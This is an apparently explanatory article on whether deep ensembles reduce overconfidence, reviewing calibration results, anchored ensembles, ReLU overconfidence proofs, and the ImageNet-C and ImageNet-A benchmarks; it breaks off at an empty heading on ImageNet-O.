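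Step 2 is harder to follow with pre-trained networks, because members that start from the same one share most of their starting weights. For one of the four tasks, Jain and Bates took TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million parameters, and trained it further to sort news articles. Members differed only in the new final layer and the randomness of training, but this still produced more disagreement than varying the data did. For another task, classifying skin lesions, they froze a pre-trained image network and trained only a small network on top of it. The frozen part is identical in every member, so if it gives two different pictures the same features, no member can tell them apart, and averaging cannot expose the problem. Both pre-trained models are small by current standards, so the ratios may not hold for large ones.

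### How many members to train

An ensemble of M members needs M times the training, storage and computation per prediction of one member. The benefit grows much more slowly. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, relate it to the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes:

ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance between members

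When M members are trained independently, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M) times its limit for a very large ensemble. Two members therefore give half the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follow this rule closely. The last column below shows the scores predicted from only the one-member and two-member scores.

| Members | Error rate | NLL | Brier score | Predicted Brier score |
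|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.276 |

Going from five members to ten doubles the compute but lowers the Brier score by only 0.005. Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018) also report in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* that five to ten members worked well.

The rule doesn't cover calibration, which can get worse as members are added. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. The calibration error rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for an ensemble of four and 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen. Over the same range, the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432.

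### Averaging well-calibrated members

This effect also occurs without mixup. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks without it on the full training set of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then fitted temperatures at different stages.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
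| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Averaging overconfident networks reduced the calibration error from 9.8% to 5.9%, but averaging well-calibrated ones raised it from 2.1% to 13.2% because the ensemble became underconfident.

That underconfidence comes from both lower confidence and higher accuracy. The scaled single networks are close to calibrated, so their mean confidence must be near their accuracy of 71%. If the ensemble's calibration error is all underconfidence, its mean confidence is about 65%. Averaging would then have lowered confidence by roughly 6 points, while it raised accuracy by almost 8. Although the ensemble is less well calibrated than the scaled single networks, it is more accurate and its Brier score is still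 lower.

Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result fixes this. Wu and Gales likewise found on CIFAR-100 that an ensemble needed its own calibration even when its members were well calibrated. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature was always below 1, so scaling made the ensemble more confident. Fifty held-out images were enough to fit the temperature on CIFAR-10, but fitting it on the training images did not work.

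Scaling the ensemble this way also raises its confidence on noise images, so anyone who plans to use the scaled version has to test that version. An unscaled ensemble may have low confidence on noise partly because it is underconfident on all inputs.

How confident the members should be also depends on the test data. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested label smoothing, which moves a little of the probability in each training label from the right class to the others. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, it reduced the calibration error of single networks from 10.7% to 8.1% but raised that of five-member ensembles from 4.2% to 4.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where single networks had an error of 16.7% without it, label smoothing reduced the ensembles' error too, from 6.5% to 4.6%.

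### Unconstrained, regularised and anchored members

The form of the regularisation penalty affects how much the members disagree. Pearce and colleagues compare three kinds of ensemble, which differ only in this penalty. For member j, the loss is

lossⱼ = −(1/N) Σₙ log pⱼ(yₙ) + (1/N) Σᵢ (θⱼᵢ − aⱼᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

The first term is the cross-entropy over N training examples, where pⱼ(yₙ) is the probability the member assigns to the correct class of example n. In the second term, θⱼᵢ is the member's i-th weight and aⱼᵢ is the value the penalty pulls it towards.

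- An unconstrained ensemble has no second term.
- A regularised ensemble has aⱼᵢ = 0 for every weight of every member.
- An anchored ensemble has a different random aⱼᵢ, the anchor, for each weight of each member. The builder draws it once, before training, from a normal distribution with variance σᵢ², usually centred on zero.

A larger variance σᵢ² spreads the anchors more widely and weakens the penalty for moving away from them. A member can start training at its anchors, but Pearce and colleagues got better results with separate random starting weights.

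Regularised and anchored ensembles differ in how they treat a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training image. The weight on the unit's output has no effect on the cross-entropy, so only the penalty can change it. The penalty drives this weight to zero in every member of a regularised ensemble, but to a different anchor in each member of an anchored one. If an unfamiliar image then activates the unit, it adds nothing to the regularised members' scores but changes the anchored members' scores by different amounts. The anchored members can therefore disagree about the image while still agreeing on the training data.

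The unconstrained members also disagree here, because the weight stays at its random starting value. In the rest of the network, no penalty limits their confidence, which leaves more overconfidence for averaging to correct.

### The Bayesian argument for anchors

Anchoring also has a theoretical motive, which is to approximate Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the prior, and updates it with the training data to get the posterior. It then averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. This can't be calculated exactly for large networks. The hope is that each member of an anchored ensemble behaves like a random draw from the posterior, so that averaging the predictions of a few members approximates the full calculation.

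With a single weight and normal distributions, it is easy to see how good the approximation is. Let the prior variance be σ², and let the training data reduce it to rσ², with r between 0 and 1. Training an anchored member gives

trained weight = (1 − r) × value that fits the data best + r × anchor

The anchors have variance σ², so the trained weights have variance r²σ². The correct posterior variance is rσ². If the data reduce the variance to a tenth of its prior value, r is 0.1, and the anchored members have only a tenth of the variance they should have. Pearce and colleagues prove more generally that anchoring centres the posterior correctly but usually underestimates its variance.

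Anchors with variance σ²/r would remove the error, but nobody knows r for the weights of a real network, so the practical method uses σ² instead.

The method is exact when r² = r, that is, when r is 0 or 1. These values correspond to the two special conditions that Pearce and colleagues identify. In the first, the training data do not constrain a weight at all, so r is 1, as for the weight on the inactive ReLU unit. In the second, weights are perfectly correlated. If the data fix the sum of two weights exactly but do not constrain their difference, r is 0 for the sum and 1 for the difference, so anchoring is exact for both.

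Pearce and colleagues argue that both conditions partly hold in neural networks. They compared anchored ensembles with an exact Bayesian method on a house-price dataset. The difference shrank as they widened the networks and added members, but a little remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units each. In their 2018 paper, they had made the stronger claim that sufficiently wide networks with these anchors give a consistent estimate of the posterior. They call the method approximate in the later paper.

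The proofs also assume that the likelihood, which measures how well given weights fit the data, has a normal shape with one peak, although a neural network's likelihood has many. Pearce and colleagues defend the assumption by varying single weights of trained networks and finding roughly normal curves around each solution.

The theory supports anchoring most strongly when inputs activate parts of the network that the training data left unconstrained, as noise images may. Closer to the training data, the underestimated variance can make the ensemble members agree too much. Even an exact posterior would not guarantee calibrated confidence because, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, Bayesian averaging can fail on shifted data if the model's assumptions are wrong.

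### Choosing the comparison models

Each comparison below tests one alternative explanation for an ensemble's lower confidence.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Single networks with and without regularisation | The penalty lowered the confidence |
| Temperature-scaled single network | Any method that flattens the probabilities would do as well |
| Larger single network of equal cost | The extra computation helped, however it was spent |
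| Models with equal accuracy on ordinary images | The ensemble is simply a better classifier |
| Models with equal confidence on ordinary images | The ensemble is less confident about everything |

The first row requires four models: a single network and an ensemble, each with and without the penalty. Pearce and colleagues omit the single network without the penalty. On CIFAR images, their ensemble without the penalty was more confident than their single network with it. The missing penalty may be the reason, but without the fourth model, nobody can tell how much the averaging helped.

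Their comparison of anchored and regularised ensembles is much cleaner because the two performed similarly on Fashion MNIST. Their accuracies were 88.0% and 87.8%, and they reached 90% confidence on 63.1% and 63.4% of the training data. If the anchored ensemble is less confident on strange images, the reason is probably not a difference in accuracy or overall confidence. The unconstrained ensemble reached 90% confidence on 73.3% of the training data, so its results on strange images are harder to compare.

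Testers can match the models' confidence without retraining them. For each model, they find the confidence threshold that a fixed share of ordinary test images (say, 66%) reaches, and then count how many strange images also reach it. A model that is merely less confident on all images gets a lower threshold, so it gains no advantage. For the same reason, temperature scaling changes the result very little.

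A larger single network may use the same amount of compute as the ensemble in training but not at each prediction, or the reverse, so the tester should state which one the comparison holds equal. Both models also need equally careful tuning, since a badly tuned large network would make the ensemble look better than it is.

### What happens to the advantage under these controls

Temperature scaling removes much of the ensemble's calibration advantage on ordinary images, but not consistently. Qin and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles of four. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error was 2.5% for a single network, 0.8% after scaling and 0.9% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble was clearly better, with an error of 2.2%, against 6.1% for a single network and 4.3% after scaling. Rahaman and Thiery found the opposite order on CIFAR-100, with 2.1% for scaled single networks and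 5.9% for the ensemble. They used a different architecture, and their single networks were more overconfident before scaling, with an error of 9.8%. Their ensemble had the better Brier score, 0.308 against 0.396, because it was more accurate.

Changing how a single network is trained can also close the gap. Qin and colleagues applied more label smoothing to training images that were easily misclassified after a small perturbation. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their single network had a calibration error of 6.4%, close to the 6.5% of an ordinary five-member ensemble. On corrupted ImageNet images, the ensemble was still better calibrated, with an error of 4.2% compared with 6.9% for the single network.

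Abe and colleagues make the most direct case that a better single network can replace an ensemble. They plotted the performance of 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models on shifted data (newly collected test sets and corrupted pictures) against their performance on familiar data. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for error rate, NLL, Brier score and a squared form of calibration error. An ensemble therefore does about as well on shifted data as a single network that matches it on familiar data. Ensembles that mixed architectures also followed the trend.

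They also compared four averaged ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set of the same kind. The two models improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set, about the same as would be found between two equally good ensembles.

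Another of their experiments suggests that disagreement between members gives little warning about unfamiliar inputs beyond the members' own uncertainty. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but individual members were also more uncertain about those images, which a tester could have measured from a single network. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, they disagreed almost equally about familiar and shifted ones.

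These results have two limits. Abe and colleagues matched models by performance, not by the computing resources they use. They cite studies in which a large network performs about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of parameters, but they also say that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. All their shifted images also belonged to one of the classes, so their findings do not show what happens on noise images, where the argument for anchoring is strongest.

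Some recent work keeps the ensemble but no longer computes the uncertainty score from the average prediction. A credal ensemble records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. These intervals define a set of possible predictions, called a credal set, and the score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) combines this score with a change in training. One member learns from all the examples in each batch, while each of the others learns only from those with the highest losses, and the smallest share any member uses is half. The experiment tests the two changes separately, measuring how well ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect CIFAR-100 pictures.

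| Training | Uncertainty score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mutual information | 0.906 |
| Standard | Credal | 0.916 |
| Emphasis on hard examples | Mutual information | 0.916 |
| Emphasis on hard examples | Credal | **0.925** |

Each change adds about 0.01, and the gains are cumulative. Training five members with the new method took only about 5% longer than standard training, so extra training time does not explain the gains. The credal score does not change the averaged probabilities, so it can improve detection without reducing the ensemble's overconfidence.

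This comparison includes no ordinary single network, so it does not show that detection requires an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but they also rate some single networks as top-tier detectors that need much less computation. These networks measure an input's distance from the training data, and a fair test of an ensemble as a detector should include one of them.

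## Testing on rotated, inverted, corrupted and noise images

Pearce and colleagues ran experiments that come fairly close to a controlled comparison. They tested most of the inputs at issue, including rotated, flipped and inverted pictures, photographs of unfamiliar things, and random pixels. On each of these they measured confidence but not accuracy. Other researchers built a standard benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, and later studies used such images to measure calibration.

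### The clothing classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 Fashion MNIST images from eight of the ten clothing classes, leaving out trousers and sneakers. Each network had three fully connected layers of 100 ReLU units. They compared a single L2-regularised network with three ensembles of five networks each: unconstrained (no penalty), regularised (weights pulled towards zero) and anchored (weights pulled towards random values). They averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

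They then showed the models nine kinds of unfamiliar images. Two were the held-out clothes, and two came from other datasets (CIFAR photographs and handwritten digits). Three were images of clothes that they rotated, flipped upside down, or inverted so that dark pixels became light. They do not give the angle of rotation.

The last two kinds of image were Gaussian noise and sparse noise. In the Gaussian noise images, each pixel value came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In the sparse noise images, each pixel had a 0.5% chance of being 50 and was otherwise zero. A 28 by 28 pixel sparse image therefore has about four bright pixels on average, and roughly one in fifty such images has none.

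The table gives the high-confidence proportion, here the percentage of pictures on which confidence reached 90%.

| Pictures | Single network, regularised | Ensemble, unconstrained | Ensemble, regularised | Ensemble, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66.0 | 73.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Sneakers (held out) | 73.9 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Trousers (held out) | 42.9 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
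| Rotated clothes | 60.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 49.7 |
| Flipped clothes | 33.0 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Inverted clothes | 34.9 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR photographs | 14.3 | 30.1 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 16.0 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.1 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Sparse noise | 45.6 | 4.8 | 17.4 | 0.6 |

Most standard errors are 1.5 percentage points or less. They are larger for the held-out clothes (up to 5.6 points) and for the unconstrained ensemble on inverted clothes (5.2 points). The anchored ensemble has the lowest figure in every row except trousers, where the regularised ensemble's figure is lower by not much more than the standard error.

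The single network was more often confident about sneakers, which it had never seen, than about its own training data. In a 2020 thesis that repeats the experiments published with colleagues, Pearce notes that mistaking a sneaker for a boot is forgivable because the two can look alike. Even a perfect method should therefore not be expected to score zero on every kind of unfamiliar picture.

### Separating averaging from the penalty

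The single regularised network and the regularised ensemble use the same penalty, so the difference between them is the effect of averaging. The difference between the regularised and anchored ensembles is the effect of the anchors. The next table gives both effects as relative changes in the high-confidence proportion.

| Pictures | Averaging five regularised networks | Replacing zero with random anchors |
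|---|---|---|
| Training data | −4% | −0.5% |
| Rotated clothes | −9% | −11% |
| Flipped clothes | −22% | −16% |
| Inverted clothes | −39% | −88% |
| CIFAR photographs | −20% | −43% |
| Handwritten digits | −55% | −43% |
| Gaussian noise | −59% | −95% |
| Sparse noise | −62% | −97% |

Averaging the members' predictions helps most on noise and least on rotated images of clothes. This is to be expected if the members agree on images that still resemble the training data and disagree on the rest.

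The anchors make the most difference on noise and on inverted clothes, where weights that the training data did not determine affect the output. Pearce and colleagues give handwritten digits as an example. Pixels in the corners may be black in every training picture, so their weights matter only if a new picture has bright corners, as an inverted one does. This explanation seems incomplete, because the unconstrained members also keep different random weights for such pixels, yet their ensemble was highly confident on 22% of the inverted clothes. The size of the random weights may matter too.

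Adding the ordinary penalty to the unconstrained ensemble cut the proportion of high-confidence predictions on CIFAR photographs from 30.1% to 11.5%, but raised it from 4.2% to 11.2% on Gaussian noise and from 4.8% to 17.4% on sparse noise. On noise, the reduced disagreement between members apparently outweighed each member's lower confidence.

Without a single unregularised network for comparison, the penalty's effect on one network cannot be observed directly, but the entropy results limit how large it can be. The members' average entropy cannot exceed the ensemble's, because the difference between the two is the members' disagreement, which is never negative.

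On CIFAR photographs, the unconstrained ensemble had a mean entropy of 0.688 nats, so a single network trained like one of its members would average at most that. The single regularised network averaged 1.176, which means the penalty alone adds at least 0.49 nats, while averaging five regularised networks adds only 0.06. The penalty therefore reduces certainty on these photographs much more than averaging does, which explains how an ensemble without it could be highly confident twice as often as a single network with it.

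The same calculation for inverted clothes gives at least 0.26 nats for the penalty and 0.18 for averaging. For Gaussian noise, it is inconclusive about the penalty because the unconstrained ensemble's entropy (1.036) is higher than the single regularised network's (0.808). Averaging clearly helps on noise, raising the entropy of regularised networks from 0.808 to 1.048.

### Where the two measures disagree

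Pearce and colleagues report that entropy and the proportion of high-confidence predictions were strongly correlated. But on distorted images of clothes, the two measures rank the single regularised network and the unconstrained ensemble in opposite orders.

| Pictures | High-confidence proportion, single | High-confidence proportion, ensemble | Entropy, single | Entropy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
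| Rotated | 60.9% | **57.1%** | **0.484** | 0.453 |
| Flipped | 33.0% | **30.0%** | **0.713** | 0.685 |
| Inverted | 34.9% | **22.2%** | **0.836** | 0.573 |

Bold marks the less certain model in each pair. The ensemble reaches 90% confidence less often, but its predictions are more certain on average. The gaps for rotated and flipped clothes are only two to three standard errors, but the entropy gap for inverted clothes is about five.

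An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on every picture, four of the ensemble's five members are certain of one class and the fifth is certain of another. The averaged probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the ensemble never reaches 90% confidence, and its entropy is 0.50 nats. On half the pictures, a single network gives 0.95 to its top class and 0.05 to one other. On the other half, it gives 0.5 to its top class and spreads the rest evenly over five others. The single network reaches 90% confidence on half the pictures, but its mean entropy is higher than the ensemble's, at 0.85 nats, and its mean confidence is lower, at 0.725 compared with 0.8.

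One dissenting member keeps a five-member ensemble below 90%, so this threshold favours ensembles whose members are nearly certain and occasionally disagree. Also reporting mean confidence or entropy would show whether the ensemble has become less certain overall.

Some of the anchored ensemble's gains also look smaller when measured by entropy. On CIFAR photographs, anchoring cut the proportion of high-confidence predictions from 11.5% to 6.5%, but entropy rose only from 1.239 to 1.251, a difference within the error. On Gaussian noise, the anchored ensemble was almost never 90% confident, but its entropy was only 1.238 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about three and a half classes. An even spread over all eight classes would give 2.08 nats.

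### Whether the confidence was deserved

Pearce and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary images of clothes but not on distorted ones. This doesn't matter for noise images, but some of the confidence that the anchored ensemble removed on distorted clothes may have been justified.

The accuracy on rotated clothes is missing, but we can roughly calculate the minimum each model would need to be calibrated. If predictions made with at least 90% confidence are calibrated, at least 90% of them are right. The single network made such predictions on 60.9% of the rotated clothes, so it would have to classify at least 55% of all rotated clothes correctly, and the anchored ensemble at least 45%. If the true accuracy was 30%, both models were overconfident, the anchored ensemble less so. The anchored ensemble may instead have been more underconfident than the single network if the true accuracy was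 80%. Without the angle of rotation, it is hard to guess which accuracy is closer to the truth.

The result for inverted clothes is just as ambiguous. A high-confidence proportion of 2.5% is excellent if the network can no longer recognise the clothes, but much too low if it still can. Anyone repeating this test already has the labels, so measuring accuracy as well would take little extra work.

### Colour photographs and film reviews

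The second image experiment used 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from eight classes for training and held out ships and dogs. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, had 8.7 million weights. The unfamiliar inputs included sparse noise and pictures with the pixels in each row shuffled ("scrambled"). The table gives the high-confidence proportion as a percentage, averaged over three runs, and includes a ten-member ensemble reported in Pearce's thesis.

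| Pictures | Single, regularised | Five, unconstrained | Five, regularised | Five, anchored | Ten, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 67.1 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Ships and dogs | 46.6 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 44.0 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 18.4 | 11.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 54.0 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| Scrambled | 45.9 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
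| Inverted | 32.4 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Sparse noise | 94.8 | 38.0 | 59.8 | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The single network was highly confident on almost every noise image. Averaging five regularised networks reduced the proportion of high-confidence predictions to 59.8%, and anchoring reduced it to 11.8%. Averaging had a larger effect on noise and the other inputs than on clothes. On scrambled images, for example, it cut the proportion from 45.9% to 10.6%, and anchoring did not lower it further.

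The three kinds of ensemble are harder to compare here than in the clothing experiment. Pearce and colleagues trained the unconstrained networks for 15 passes through the data, the anchored ones for 25 and the regularised ones for 30, to make the methods' accuracy and confidence on training data roughly similar. Stopping early limits how far the weights can grow, so the "unconstrained" networks were also regularised in a way.

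Pearce's thesis also includes a six-layer network with 0.3 million weights. Comparing the two single networks suggests that greater size can make overconfidence worse. The larger network was only slightly more accurate (81.6% against 80.1%), but it was highly confident on 46.6% of the ships and dogs, compared with 19.6% for the smaller network. It was also confident more often on every other kind of unfamiliar picture.

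The effect of the ordinary penalty depended on the architecture. On noise, the regularised ensemble was highly confident less often than the unconstrained one with the small network (22.3% against 30.7%), but more often with the large one. On scrambled pictures and handwritten digits, it was highly confident more often with the small network and less often with the large one. With the small network, the unconstrained ensemble was also highly confident on fewer digits than the anchored one (10.5% against 13.8%). The results have no standard errors, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

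Doubling the ensemble from five members to ten cut the proportion of noise images that reached the 90% threshold from 18.2% to 8.2% with the small network, but raised it from 11.8% to 16.1% with the large one. Part of the increase may come from the threshold, since ten members can still reach 90% when one member disagrees and five cannot.

In the third experiment, the networks were trained to label 25,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, then tested on news reports and three kinds of nonsense text. The table again gives the percentage of inputs classified with at least 90% confidence, averaged over five runs.

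| Text | Single, regularised | Five, unconstrained | Five, regularised | Five, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (training data) | 63.7 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| News reports | 11.9 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| One word repeated | 15.3 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Random words | 21.1 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Random rare words | 32.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

On most of these inputs, nearly all of the improvement over the single network comes from averaging. The anchors make a large relative difference only on strings drawn from the 100 rarest words. This fits the theory behind anchoring, because training constrains the weights for those words least.

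### Why confidence can rise far from the data

The single network is 95% likely to be highly confident about a few bright dots, and there is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. A ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 far from its training data, and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* gives a short proof.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The scaled input travels along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, the score for class k is

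sₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants for that region. If c is the class with the largest vₖ · x, the confidence is

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(α (vₖ − v_c) · x + aₖ − a_c))

Every (vₖ − v_c) · x is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical v in the region, which holds for practically any trained network. Temperature scaling does not prevent the high confidence, because after the scores are divided by T, an input about T times as far away gets the same confidence.

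Because real images have bounded pixel values, Hein and colleagues also tested whether the effect appears within the normal range. They multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the values back to the normal range, which at that factor sets about 88% of them to full brightness. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the clipped images. For networks trained on three other datasets, this share was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

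Milder noise also produced high confidence. Each noise image was made by shuffling the pixels of a training image or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast to fill the normal range. All the networks were trained with weight decay.

| Training data | Classes | Mean confidence on ordinary test images | Mean confidence on noise | AUROC, ordinary against noise |
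|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.998 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.672 |

The appropriate confidence on noise is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred, so all four networks were badly overconfident. The digit network's confidence still separated noise from digits almost perfectly, because it was even higher on digits.

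These were single networks, but the theorem also applies to each member of an ensemble. Far enough from the training data, each member's confidence in some class approaches 1, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that predict the most common class. With five members, that share is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2.

The noise used by Pearce and colleagues may come close to this limit. They describe a pixel value of 50 as large, so the sparse images presumably lie well outside the normal range. If five completely certain members voted at random among eight classes, their ensemble's mean entropy would be 1.29 nats. The anchored ensemble's was 1.24 on Gaussian noise and 1.19 on sparse noise. The match is only suggestive without the members' individual confidence, because less certain members that agreed more often could produce the same values.

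Noise with extreme pixel values also poorly represents what a camera might produce, so testers should include noise within the normal pixel range and report how they scaled it.

### The standard corruption benchmark

Blur, fog and sensor noise are more likely in practice than images of random pixels, and they don't change the correct label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of such changes, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity.

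| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Let E(s, c) be the error rate at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error is

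CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, usually given as a percentage. A network can score well simply because it is more accurate on all images. A second measure, the relative corruption error, therefore subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

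In the first results, ResNet-50 had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, so it also made fewer errors on corrupted photographs. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative terms, because corruption reduced the accuracy of newer networks about as much as that of older ones.

An ensemble raises the same problem, because it is usually more accurate than its members on clean images. A tester can treat overconfidence the same way, by measuring mean confidence minus accuracy on corrupted images and subtracting the value for clean images. The difference is how much overconfidence the corruption added.

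ImageNet-C does not measure confidence, so testers have to add calibration measures. Under its protocol, networks should not be trained on the 15 test corruptions, but ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring is allowed. Each category has an extra corruption for use during development. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a version for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also contains slight compression damage. Regenerating the corruptions without compression may give slightly different results.

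A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's prediction changes between frames of a short sequence in which a photograph gradually shifts, tilts or brightens. The score does not use predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration.

An average over 15 corruptions also depends on which 15 they are. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the choice can change an estimate of robustness considerably. Two corruptions overlap, in its terms, if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. Gaussian and shot noise probably overlap, since their corruption errors never differ by more than two percentage points across the seven networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich list. Averaging both in effect counts one weakness twice. If an ensemble handles noise well, its average will look better than its performance on blur or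 fog warrants, so the results for each corruption should accompany the average.

### Ensembles on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian uncertainty methods on classification tasks, in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison on shifted data. They measured both accuracy and calibration on test data that included rotated digits and corrupted images. Measuring both addresses the main gap in the clothing experiment, which could not show whether a fall in confidence on rotated pictures was good or bad. *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* (2025) cites the study as evidence that plain averaging outperforms more specialised methods.

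In experiments by Qin and colleagues, averaging five networks reduced calibration error by about 60% on corrupted images from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Calibration error is stronger evidence about overconfidence than the proportion of high-confidence predictions, because it takes accuracy into account.

The results of Abe and colleagues suggest that a better single network might do as well as an ensemble. The evidence that ensembles are better calibrated than their own members is much stronger, and in 2025 Roschewitz and colleagues extended it from artificial corruptions to realistic shifts.

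Equal weighting may not be the best way to combine an ensemble's members. *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* adapts the Dawid–Skene method, which combines labels from several people of unknown reliability. For each person, the method estimates a confusion matrix, which shows how often they give each label to items of each true class, and uses it to weight their answers. The adapted version replaces the people with ensemble members and uses their full probabilities instead of only their top choices. In the paper's experiments, this weighting beat equal averaging on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

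Dawid–Skene methods normally estimate reliability from how well the answers agree, without knowing the true labels. They can give less weight to a member that often disagrees with the others. But if most members make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable, and reweighting them is unlikely to lower the ensemble's confidence.

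## Testing on natural adversarial images

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, the two collections of natural adversarial images, may be a harder test for ensembles than blur or random pixels, because different networks often fail on the same images. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Dan Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao, Steven Basart, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, introduced both collections. This paper is easy to confuse with the corruption benchmark paper, which Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Dietterich.

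### Building ImageNet-A

The photographs in ImageNet-A show objects from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every error to be a serious one, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier would say less about a network's faults. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, relying on the labels that users had supplied, and then filtered them in four steps:

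1. Two ResNet-50 networks classify ten crops of each photograph. If they get any crop right, the photograph is out.
2. A photograph is also out if either network gives the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. No single confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, may appear more than 15 times.
4. People go through the remaining photographs and select clear ones that show only one class.

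The dragonfly images in ImageNet-A were chosen from 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and people selected 80, or about one in a thousand of the original photographs. Because filtering with the networks removed 89% of the photographs, a network can score close to zero on ImageNet-A and still recognise most dragonflies. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

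### Building ImageNet-O

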